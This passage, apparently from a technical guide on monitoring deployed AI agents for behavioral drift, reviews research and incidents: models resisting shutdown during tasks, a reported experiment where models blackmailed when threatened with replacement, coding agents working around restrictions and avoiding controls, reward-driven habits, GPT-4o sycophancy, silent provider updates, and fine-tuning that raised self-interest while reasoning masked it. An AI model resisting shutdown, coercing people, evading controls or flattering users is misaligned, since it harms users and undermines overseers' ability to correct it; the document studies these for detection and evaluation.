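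*Instrumental Choices* (2026) similarly varied the circumstances of agents that could complete realistic tasks faster by breaking a rule. Violations were rare overall. Making the shortcut more useful or indispensable increased them more than raising the stakes of the task did. The researchers conclude that incentives partly caused the violations, but they found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests. The behavior was consistent with pursuing a goal, but that goal may simply have been to finish the assigned task.

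### The shutdown experiments

Shutdown experiments show how easily observers can mistake an assigned task for a model's own goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models worked through a list of math problems. Partway through, each model received a warning that requesting the next problem would shut it down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and answered more problems in 88–95% of runs.

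An instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 2% of runs for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction", Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs. The resistance could reflect a drive to survive or an attempt to finish the task, which shutdown would have prevented.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, built a similar test to separate these explanations. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition:

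| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown has priority, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus notice that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

A model that tried to save its answers first counted as not complying, so the 7% does not mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in 93% of runs. In a third of the failures without advance warning, the model's reasoning also showed confusion about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

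A goal of surviving would give a model reason to resist shutdown both during the task and after it, while a goal of finishing the task would give it no reason to resist afterward. In the last row of the table, where the task was already finished, Gemini complied every time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs, both in this condition and with the clearer instructions.

The effect of clearer instructions is harder to interpret, because an agent can have a goal and still give more weight to an explicit order. This also limits the test of the threat of replacement. The researchers tried the threat only with the strongest instruction, which could have overridden a mild preference for survival. Adding it to the version with 84% compliance would have been a more sensitive test. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that ambiguous instructions have too large an effect in this setting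 for it to provide good evidence of such a preference, though they do not rule one out.

One commenter on the post accepted the data but disputed its significance, arguing that shutdown would hinder almost any task, so a model may avoid it in many tasks just to finish each one, even without a lasting drive to survive. A reply distinguished a goal the user supplies, which clearer instructions can limit, from one the model carries from task to task. Another commenter cited an Anthropic experiment in which most models resorted to blackmail when threatened with replacement, even without an assigned goal. Anthropic could not tell how much of this behavior came from a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning or suspicion of the setup.

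The shop should remove the assigned task before attributing a goal to the agent. If the agent overpays only while a conversation is open, it may be trying to close cases, as assigned. The shop could test this by letting the agent add a refund after the case closes but before the customer leaves a rating.

### A formal measure of goal-directedness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that attributing goals to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies this idea by measuring how much better assuming a particular goal predicts the system's behavior than guessing at random.

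In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time. The calculation has four steps:

1. Assume that the mouse wants the cheese. For each possible level of success, describe the most random behavior that would achieve it.
2. Choose the description that best predicts the real mouse. Here it is a mouse that moves toward the cheese 80% of the time.
3. Calculate the average logarithm of the probability that this description gives to the real moves: 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.
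4. Subtract the result for random guessing, log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19.

A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

A log can show what the agent did, but for this calculation the analyst also has to know what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. MacDermott and colleagues therefore require the ability to run other behaviors in the same environment. The shop would need a simulation in which customers respond to refunds roughly as real customers do.

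The analyst also has to choose which outcomes might be goals. Almost any behavior looks purposeful if the goal is defined as producing exactly that behavior, so the outcomes should be separate from the agent's own actions. If the analyst omits the real goal, the score may be misleadingly low. The score can also change with the inputs, so two almost identical agents can receive very different scores if they spend their time in different situations.

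The measure can also mislead when the behavior is rare. In a constructed example, an agent can only overpay or pay correctly, half of its conversations end with a rating, and overpaying improves the rating. An agent choosing at random would overpay half the time, so one that overpays in only 2% of rated conversations appears to be avoiding good ratings, and the measure counts avoidance as goal-directed too. When the rate rises to 6%, the score falls from 0.30 to 0.23, even though the agent has begun to seek good ratings. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version that gives avoidance a negative score. That score would correctly rise, from −0.30 to −0.23, but the shop would learn more by comparing the rates directly.

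### What OpenAI found in its agents' logs

OpenAI has looked for motives in the logs of its coding agents, including their written reasoning. In March 2026 it reported that the agents could be too eager to work around restrictions to achieve a user's goal, but that it had found no evidence of motives beyond the original task, such as self-preservation or scheming. That conclusion depends on how well the monitor, one of OpenAI's own models, can detect such motives.

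OpenAI's later *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that models became worse at remembering their instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember better also kept them aligned for longer. Some apparent disregard for users' limits may therefore have been forgetting rather than pursuit of a goal. Forgetting can't explain every case, because the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was deliberately avoiding a control.

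In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) qualified the March conclusion. It described agents that sought reward, persisted with seemingly impossible tasks and adopted goals from one another. So an agent can acquire a goal that was in neither its original instructions nor its training. If the shop's refund agent exchanges messages with other agents, the shop also needs to log those messages and check whether the overpayments began after one of them.

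## Finding which part of the system changed, with three incidents

The shop's agent may overpay because of a goal, a habit or a fault. In each case, the shop has to find which part of the system changed before it can fix the problem. The shop can test its own instructions, software, memory and tools directly. A hosted model is harder to test, because the provider can replace it without notice and the shop sees only the model's answers.

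### Dates, versions and settings

The search starts with the estimated change point and a list of everything the shop and its suppliers released in the weeks before it. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) similarly matched release dates to score changes for a production agent that conducts interviews. For each release, it compared scores from the two batches of recordings before and the two after, adjusting for differences between reviewers. Scores changed a lot at releases in April and late July, but hardly at all at one in mid-July.

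The same comparison covered 23 April, when the model's vendor launched a new version. The agent ran on fixed model versions, so the launch could not have affected it, and the scores barely moved. The shop should pick a few dates of its own when nothing changed, because if scores jump as much on those dates, a jump at a release is only weak evidence that the release caused it. The evidence here is limited because each comparison uses only four batches and the agent's behavior also shifted between batches without any release. The paper therefore reports the results as rough estimates of the size of each change and does not claim statistical significance.

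A list of releases includes only the changes that somebody recorded. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) tested an automatic record that stores a hash of each listed component, a short code that changes whenever the component does. The researchers changed the sampling temperature or added an instruction through the template that formats chats, neither of which was on the list. Between 33% and 78% of outputs changed, yet the check passed every time. When they reworded the system prompt in a way that changed no decisions, the check failed every time. A matching hash therefore shows only that the listed components are unchanged, and a mismatch identifies a possible cause that still has to be tested.

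The next step is to break down the scores by model version, prompt version, reasoning setting and kind of task. If overpayments rose only where the agent used the new pricing tool, that suggests the tool is the cause, though those customers may also have had unusual claims. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) advises against causal claims from logs unless an experiment, or something close to one, targets the suspected cause. A gradual release can serve as that experiment if the shop chooses at random which customers get the new version first.

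### Crossing, removing and rolling back

Suppose the shop changed both its model and its instructions in April. It can replay the same requests through all four combinations (the overpayment rates are constructed):

| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2% | 3% |
| New model | 2% | 6% |

Changing only the model in the old system adds nothing, and changing only the instructions adds one point. The other three of the four points appear only when both are changed. Perhaps the new model follows literally a vague sentence about fairness that had no effect on the old model. A team that tested each change separately before release might well have approved both.

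The number of combinations to test grows quickly, and five components with two versions each already make 32. Ablation needs fewer tests because it restores or removes one component of the current system at a time. In the example, restoring the old model lowers the rate by three points and restoring the old instructions lowers it by four. These drops add up to seven points, more than the total rise of four, because each repair breaks the same harmful combination. Ablation fails when two changes would each cause the fault on their own, because removing one leaves the other in place. The shop then has to remove both together.

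If the changes came one after another, the shop can instead test the middle version and keep halving the range. It would need four comparisons to find the cause among 16 releases, provided that one release caused the whole change and each comparison is large enough to give the right result.

That last condition is hard to meet. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) describes seven runs of one unchanged financial research agent on the same 18 questions, all scored by the same judge. The agent met between 105 and 123 of 149 criteria, a range of 12 percentage points. From one run to the next, 15 to 28 criteria switched between met and unmet. The agent's automatic tuning process can accept a change that raises the pass rate by one point in a single run, so it could easily accept a change that has no effect.

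Old and new versions should also run alternately on the same day. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of coding agents on hosted models, ran the versions in one study on consecutive days, so the gain it measured includes the effect of any change the host made overnight.

The test setup is another component to cross. *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026) repeated an evaluation in which a model had shown a weakness in its beliefs during games. The weakness reappeared with the original setup, but using a rebuilt setup in the same period, under the same model name, shifted the result by about as much as the weakness itself. An analyst who compared the old result with a rerun on the rebuilt setup would have concluded that the model had changed. The study could trace the shift to the setup as a whole but not to any one part of it.

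Finally, the shop can roll back the suspected change. It should start with a random half of its customers, because the week after an alarm usually looks better whatever the shop does. If overpayments fall only in the half with the old version, the rollback has fixed the fault and confirmed its source. Rolling back a large release confirms only that something in the release was responsible.

### Detecting a silent change in a hosted model

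None of this works when the provider has replaced the model without notice, because the shop has no old version to restore. The model's name doesn't guarantee the same setup either. *Silent Updates* (2026) describes hosts that serve models differently under the same name. Microsoft's Azure applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own service lacks, and only one of seven hosts published the numerical precision at which it runs each model.

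An outsider can still compare answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from a reference version and as many from the service under test. Their preferred measure of similarity between two answers is the number of positions at which both have the same token. The test then calculates

distance = average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

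If both samples come from the same model, the distance averages zero. Shuffling answers between the samples shows how large a distance can arise by chance. Against models that the researchers had compressed or watermarked, the test had a median power of 77.4%. When a model had been fine-tuned on computer code, the test also detected the change in its answers about encyclopedia articles, so a change made for one purpose can be visible in other tasks. In summer 2024, answers from 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models differed from those produced by the weights that Meta had published. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compared word choice and emotional tone instead of raw text.

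These tests need many long answers, which makes frequent checks expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced the test to a single token:

1. Send the model the letter "x" and request one token in reply.
2. Record the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each of the likeliest tokens.
3. Repeat this in two periods, and average the values for each token in each period.
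4. Take the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages, and test it by shuffling in the same way.

The probabilities have to be averaged because they fluctuate even when the model stays the same. A server processes each request together with other customers' requests and may run successive requests on different chips. The method works because most changes to a model alter nearly all its weights slightly, which shifts the probabilities even for a meaningless prompt.

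However, only 23% of the services the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. It sets the temperature to zero, where a model should always choose its most likely token, and uses prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied. On such a prompt, tiny rounding differences make the answer switch between the two. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, so one of the answers disappears. To find these prompts, the team sent each candidate three times and kept those that gave more than one answer. The search succeeded on about three quarters of 131 services. The method first collects 50 reference answers per prompt, and each later check needs only three answers to each of five prompts.

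Both teams tested their methods on copies of open models with small, known changes. The score in the table is the chance that a changed model looks more different from the original than an unchanged one does, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Method | What it needs | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers (2024) | Long answers | 0.67 | $146 |
| Accuracy on algebra questions | Short answers | 0.88 | $332 |
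| Token probabilities (2025) | One token with its probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Near-tied prompts (2026) | One token | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The last row comes from a later test with more models. In that test, a version of the 2024 method at temperature zero scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year, about 30 times as much as the near-tied prompts.

On real services, the 2025 method flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one provider) in a little over four months. All but three involved open-weight models, whose users might expect stability because the weights are public. The team had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two never answered, and two declined to give details, though one of those two said it made changes regularly. The 2026 method flagged 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. One flag matched an entry in a provider's public changelog, which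 showed that the provider had redirected a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's name to a different, 14-billion-parameter model. The 2026 method flagged about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, compared with 0.9 for the 2025 method, but the two studies watched different services and used different thresholds.

### From a flag to a change in behavior

A flag from any of these methods means that the output distribution has moved, but it does not show the direction or the cause. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) reports a flag in December 2025 that the provider, Parasail, confirmed was caused by a hardware change. Parasail had moved the unaltered model to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

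A model's wording may also change without affecting its decisions. *AgentProv* (2026) compared nine endpoints with reference versions. The 2024 test by Gao and colleagues found a difference in eight of them and another text-based test found one in seven, but a test of which tool the model chose found a difference in only two. Nobody knows what those services were running, so the tests may also differ in how many changes they miss. Still, the shop cares about refunds, not phrasing. It could run the cheap tracker every hour and, when the tracker flags a change, replay its stored refund requests to see whether the amounts rose, fell or stayed the same.

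Trackers that test a provider's programming interface (API) can also miss changes in its consumer product. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to Claude Sonnet 5's chat interface daily for 29 days. On six days in September 2026, the model gave its knowledge cutoff as August instead of January. On those days its comments were about 16% longer and it rated political reforms as having smaller effects, while its scores for presidential actions hardly changed. Models often misreport their cutoffs, but the days were grouped by the reported cutoff without using the ratings, so the difference in ratings is good evidence that Anthropic served another model or configuration under the same name.

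Comparing a model's web and API outputs can help locate a change. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a test in October 2025 in which xAI's Grok 4 scored a piece of pseudo-science. On the web, the scores ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. Two weeks later they ranged from 70 to 75. The API average was 24.8 both times, which suggests that the web product's instructions or software changed, rather than the underlying model. The web scores had become both more consistent and more favorable to the pseudo-science, so a monitor that tracked only their spread would have recorded an improvement.

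Without such a comparison, a silent update is only one of several possible explanations. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o to evaluate other agents. A measure of the coupling between evaluator and agents averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. It checked that the protocol and model name were the same, but a fault in the test software could also produce exactly zero every time. A fingerprint of the model from May would have helped to distinguish a silent update from a software fault.

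### One model name, two months apart

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) measured the direction of a change behind a single model name. The study tested "gpt-5-chat-latest", an API name that OpenAI points at whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses. In 14 conversations of 20 turns each, another language model played a trusting user who raised conspiracy theories, signs of mania or odd scientific ideas. A fixed version of GPT-5 then graded every reply for four harmful behaviors, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as referring the user to help.

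The team ran its test in early October 2025 and compared the results with SpiralBench, an existing benchmark that had used the same openings in mid-August. In August, harmful behavior was roughly ten times as intense as helpful behavior. In October, helpful behavior dominated by what the team describes as a similar margin. Human graders found a smaller ratio in October, giving helpful behavior 5.05 points per turn and harmful behavior 1.95.

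GPT-4o's scores stayed roughly level across the same two periods. A change in the grader or the simulated user is therefore an unlikely explanation, since either would probably have moved both models' scores. The reversal is also far larger than the smallest difference that most of the tests above can detect. But there were only 14 conversations per model, and the August run belonged to a separate project, so a difference in setup that affected only GPT-5 remains possible. Kaplan also points out that the provider may repoint the model name at any time, so the change, though silent, broke no promise of a fixed version.

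The same study found large differences between the API and the chat product. GPT-4o's harmful behavior scored 12.70 per turn through the API and 7.40 in the chat interface, although OpenAI offers the API version for evaluating the chat model. An operator should therefore test the product its customers use, even when another version with the same name is more convenient to test.

### Claude Code, March to April 2026

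In early March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, began to complain that it had become less intelligent. Later reports described forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools, and some users found that they reached their usage limits sooner. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Dates | Where it applied | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users who kept the default | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
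| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sessions after an idle hour | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sessions with the new system prompt | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The company had deliberately cut the reasoning effort to stop long waits, and its own tests had shown only slightly lower performance. The bug came from an attempt to save money. The software was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but it kept doing so on every turn. The model therefore kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Each deletion also forced the system to reprocess text it would otherwise have kept ready, which probably explains the usage limits.

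The changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". At first Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its staff's use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Many employees were using a test build instead of the public one. An unrelated experiment on the company's servers made the bug harder to reproduce, and a change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. After investigators reached the bug, they still needed more than a week to find and confirm its cause.

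Anthropic used ablation to trace the system prompt incident to a new instruction, which limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop this small is easy to miss. If it were three percentage points from a pass rate of 70% (an illustrative figure), an unpaired comparison would need about 3,750 independent tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting it. Pairing and repeated runs would reduce that number.

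Some users had looked for the cause in their own logs. One analyzed locally stored transcripts and concluded that the depth of the model's thinking had fallen by about 67% by late February. Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News as bcherny that a change the user blamed had affected only the display. The change had also stopped the program from storing the reasoning in local transcripts, so they would contain less of it even if the model was thinking as much as before. Cherny acknowledged that two other changes in February would have affected thinking depth. None of the three changes in Anthropic's account can explain a fall by late February, since the first dates from 4 March.

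The log fields recommended earlier would have shortened the search. If each record had included the reasoning setting and software version, an analyst could have compared users who kept the default with those who had switched back to high effort. Plotting quality against the time since a session's last idle hour would have revealed the bug. According to Anthropic's dates, none of the three changes was active between 10 and 16 April, so a plot of quality by date should also have shown a recovery, though users who had not yet updated would have blurred it. Replays would have been useful only if they ran on the public build.

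A tracker of the hosted model would have found no change, because the API was unaffected. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) also concluded from Anthropic's account that the fault was in the software around the models, not in the models themselves. An unchanged fingerprint on the API would have given a Claude Code user a strong reason to examine that software first.

### The goblins, 2025 to 2026

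In the second incident, training caused a consistent lean. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. The company first measured this in November 2025, when it checked for verbal tics after users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the GPT-5.1 launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

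These rises did not seem alarming, because no evaluation score had fallen sharply and a single goblin in an answer could be charming. Taken alone, the count could also have reflected a fashion among users or a growing share of users who had chosen a playful style.

After GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, OpenAI broke down the log by personality setting. Responses with the "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response with that setting as without it. A general trend in word use would have spread the mentions more evenly across settings. The setting's system prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of the pattern, but mentions had also increased from one model to the next.

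To find the source, OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to compare pairs of reinforcement learning outputs that answered the same task, where only one output contained a creature word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the output with the creature word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets. It could be as few as 16 of 21, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. The same percentage across many more datasets would be stronger evidence.

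This reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but a third of the mentions came from other conversations. OpenAI tracked the words during training and found that mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI attributes this to a loop in which training rewarded some playful answers that contained creatures, the model produced more of them, and some of its answers became examples for later training. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many with goblins and gremlins, and the audit also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

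OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned the creatures less often. GPT-5.5 launched without that personality but mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did without it, so the habit had become part of the model. GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so the company could only add an instruction to Codex against mentioning them. For later training, it removed the reward and filtered the examples.

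The evidence that the reward was the original cause is strong but indirect. OpenAI does not report a comparison between two models trained identically except for that reward. Such a comparison would be the equivalent of crossing old and new components.

Signed counts on fixed prompts would have revealed the drift early, but nobody could have known in advance to count goblins. Reading a random part of the log without a checklist was more likely to turn them up, and a baseline fixed before GPT-5.1 would then have shown the full rise.

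### GPT-4o's sycophancy, April 2025

In the third incident, the faulty version scored better on the usual measurements. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's evaluations looked generally good before the release. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, mostly in tone and style. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the positive results despite the testers' concerns.

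User approval was a poor measure of this fault because people can like an answer for agreeing with them, so a model that flatters more may score better. The update had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of ratings, so its results could easily favor the tendency that the training had strengthened. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, likewise attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

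By Sunday, 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Repairing the fault quickly through the prompt did not show that the prompt had caused it, just as Codex's instruction against goblins did not. The rollback showed that the fault came from the update, but the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

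Signed flips, counted as toward or away from the user's opinion, would have suited this case well. Conversations where the user is plainly wrong would have been the most informative, because agreement there can't be mistaken for accuracy. A judge with fixed human labels for flattery could have scored those conversations without relying on whether users were pleased.

Such a test could have stopped the release, but finding the responsible part would have taken more work. OpenAI reports no experiment that separates the changes. Trying every combination of just the three it names would mean training and testing eight versions of the model, which may be why a company with a working old version would roll back first.

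## Deciding that nothing has drifted

An alarm that has not gone off is weak evidence of stability, because the change may be too small for it. The shop set its CUSUM to catch a violation rate that doubles from 2% to 4%. If the rate rose only to 2.5%, the alarm would take about 100,000 conversations, or 20 months, to go off on average. By then the agent would have committed about 500 extra violations. (These figures are constructed, as are all later ones about the shop.)

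A significance test that finds no drift doesn't establish that nothing has drifted. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, describe "no significant difference" as one of the most widely misread results in science. It can mean that nothing important changed, or that the data were too few or too noisy to show a change.

### Showing that any change is tolerable

Statistics can't show that a change is exactly zero. An equivalence test can show that any change is too small to matter:

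1. Before looking at the data, choose the largest change that would be tolerable.
2. Test whether the data rule out a rise larger than this, and separately whether they rule out a larger fall, each at the 5% level.
3. If they rule out both, conclude that behavior is equivalent in the two periods.

The analyst can reach the same decision by checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within the limits. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error rate, which leaves 5% outside the interval at each end.

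Suppose the shop will tolerate a change of half a percentage point, and the violation rate moves from 2.0% to 2.2%. The verdict depends on how much data lies behind the two rates:

| Conversations in each period | 90% interval for the change, in points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | −1.3 to +1.7 | Undecided |
| 5,000 | −0.3 to +0.7 | Undecided |
| 20,000 | 0.0 to +0.4 | Equivalent |
| 100,000 | +0.1 to +0.3 | Equivalent, though the rate has changed |

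An ordinary significance test would detect no difference in any of the top three rows. It would detect one in the bottom row, but that change is still within the range the shop chose to accept.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends basing the limit on the smallest effect that anyone would care about, which differs from field to field. A generic drug, for example, counts as equivalent to the original if the 90% interval for the ratio of their levels in the body lies between 0.80 and 1.25. If a violation costs the shop $30 and it can absorb $750 a month, it could set the limit at 25 more violations in 5,000 conversations, or half a percentage point. It has to choose the limit before seeing the results, because anyone who has already seen an interval that ends at +0.7 will be tempted to call 0.7 tolerable.

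Tight limits need a lot of data. If the rate is truly unchanged at 2%, the shop needs about 13,400 conversations in each period for an 80% chance of concluding equivalence within half a point. That is almost three months of traffic. A limit of one point needs only about 3,400. The shop also has to fix the amount of data in advance, since repeating the test every day until the interval falls within the limits would make false conclusions of "no drift" more likely.

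### Behavior that never appeared

Some behavior is so rare that the log contains no examples. Suppose the agent has not threatened a customer in 3,000 independent conversations. If the true rate of threats is π, the chance of seeing none is (1 − π)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this chance to 5% and solving gives the highest rate still compatible with the log at 95% confidence:

π = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.1%

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives this formula for side effects that never occur in a small trial. A common shortcut, the rule of three, is to divide 3 by the number of cases. At a rate of 0.1%, the agent would still threaten five of the shop's customers a month.

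*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reports zero events to ask how thorough the search was and how many people it covered. If the shop's judge detects only half of all threats, the bound doubles to 0.2%. If the 3,000 records are turns from 300 sessions, and an agent that threatens once tends to do so again in the same session, the sample is closer to 300 independent cases and the bound is about 1%.

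Williams and colleagues calculated a more cautious bound for new kinds of misbehavior by GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT. They assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 logged items, and allowed for up to ten kinds. The audit found none, so under those assumptions they could rule out any new kind with a rate above about 0.003%. The rule of three would have given 0.0004%, but it applies only if the audit catches every odd conversation. The evidence that the audit is as sensitive as they assumed is weak, since it comes from one fairly common behavior, the calculator hacking described earlier.

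### A test on drift of known size

Finding out how far to trust a clean result requires testing a system that is known to have drifted. Kaplan did this with two open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which can't. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of each on 6,000 medical questions and answers, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all from copy to copy while keeping the questions and the amount of training the same.

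Each copy was compared with one trained only on correct advice, not with the original model. Comparing it with the original would have made the side effects of fine-tuning look like effects of the harmful content. Training on correct advice alone lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

Kaplan used three sets of questions:

- **Self-interest:** 30 questions, each in six wordings, on whether the model declines resources or access that its task doesn't need.
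- **Oversight:** 30 questions, also in six wordings, on whether it accepts being stopped or modified.
- **Harmful requests:** 35 requests from an existing benchmark, HarmBench, on whether it refuses.

The null test described earlier showed how much the scores of an unchanged model vary. Kaplan used this variation to calculate the smallest change that each comparison would detect 80% of the time. With reasoning on, Qwen gave the acceptable answer to about 95% of the self-interest questions, so its answers varied little and a drop of about 3 points was detectable. With reasoning off, or with Llama, the smallest detectable change was about 6.5 to 11 points for self-interest or oversight and 11 to 23 for harmful requests. Most of the noise came from the models and not the classifier, so detecting smaller changes requires more questions. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times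 as many.

The preliminary run mentioned earlier shows why a verdict of "no drift" shouldn't rest on an overall score. The self-interest score dropped sharply, but the average over all seven kinds of behavior fell by only 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4. With more questions, Kaplan might well have shown that the average was stable to within five points while the model was becoming much more self-interested.

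The shop should therefore require every behavior on its list to pass its own equivalence test. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because a single failure blocks the verdict. Requiring every test to pass does take more data. If each of 20 unrelated behaviors has an 80% chance of passing when nothing has changed, all 20 will pass only about 1% of the time. To raise that chance to 80%, the shop would need roughly twice as many conversations.

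### Drift that reasoning kept out of the answers

Kaplan's main result is that one setting can hide a large change. The table gives the change in acceptable self-interest answers, in percentage points, compared with the copy trained on correct advice. The last column is a reading of Qwen's internal state for power-seeking, as a share of its shift at 100% harmful data:

| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Qwen, internal reading |
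|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 100% |

With reasoning on, Kaplan detected no drift until 90% of the training data was harmful. With reasoning off, the same copies steadily worsened, roughly in step with the internal reading. Their medical advice followed the same pattern. At 75% harmful data, Qwen gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

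With reasoning on, the 75% copy would even pass an equivalence test, because its 90% interval lay within 2.9 points of zero, well inside the five points that Kaplan used as a reference. Kaplan did not formally fix that limit before measuring, though, and the interval leaves out the differences between servers mentioned earlier. The verdict would be correct with reasoning on, but an operator who later turned reasoning off to save money would be running a very different system.

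A little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate run, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the 75% copy's drift from 21 points to 5, although Kaplan usually cut the model off before it finished. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots or a repeated sentence reduced the drift from 23 points to 15, though this effect is less certain.

Kaplan considers several explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also bring back more of the behavior that the developer originally trained. Finally, reasoning raised every copy's score, which left less room at the top of the scale for differences to show, but this can't account for a gap of 30 points. Kaplan found little sign that the model reached a bad conclusion in its reasoning and then concealed it. A classifier found that pattern in under 2% of replies,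 though it had been checked only on answers.

Several controls support the main result. Repeating the training with a different random seed produced similar drift. A second judge, using a seven-point scale, also found no change in the 75% copy with reasoning on. Training on risky financial advice lowered Llama's self-interest score by 41 points. When Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges into the conversation without any fine-tuning, Qwen's answers shifted by no more than 2.5 points.

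The study covers two small models, drift that Kaplan induced on purpose, and chat questions about three kinds of behavior. It did not test provider updates. Most harmful shares had only one training run, so the exact share at which the drift appeared is uncertain. Nobody knows whether reasoning hides drift as well in much larger models. Even so, the shop can test its agent at every reasoning setting it might use, which requires no access to the model's internals.

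### Monitoring a model's internal state

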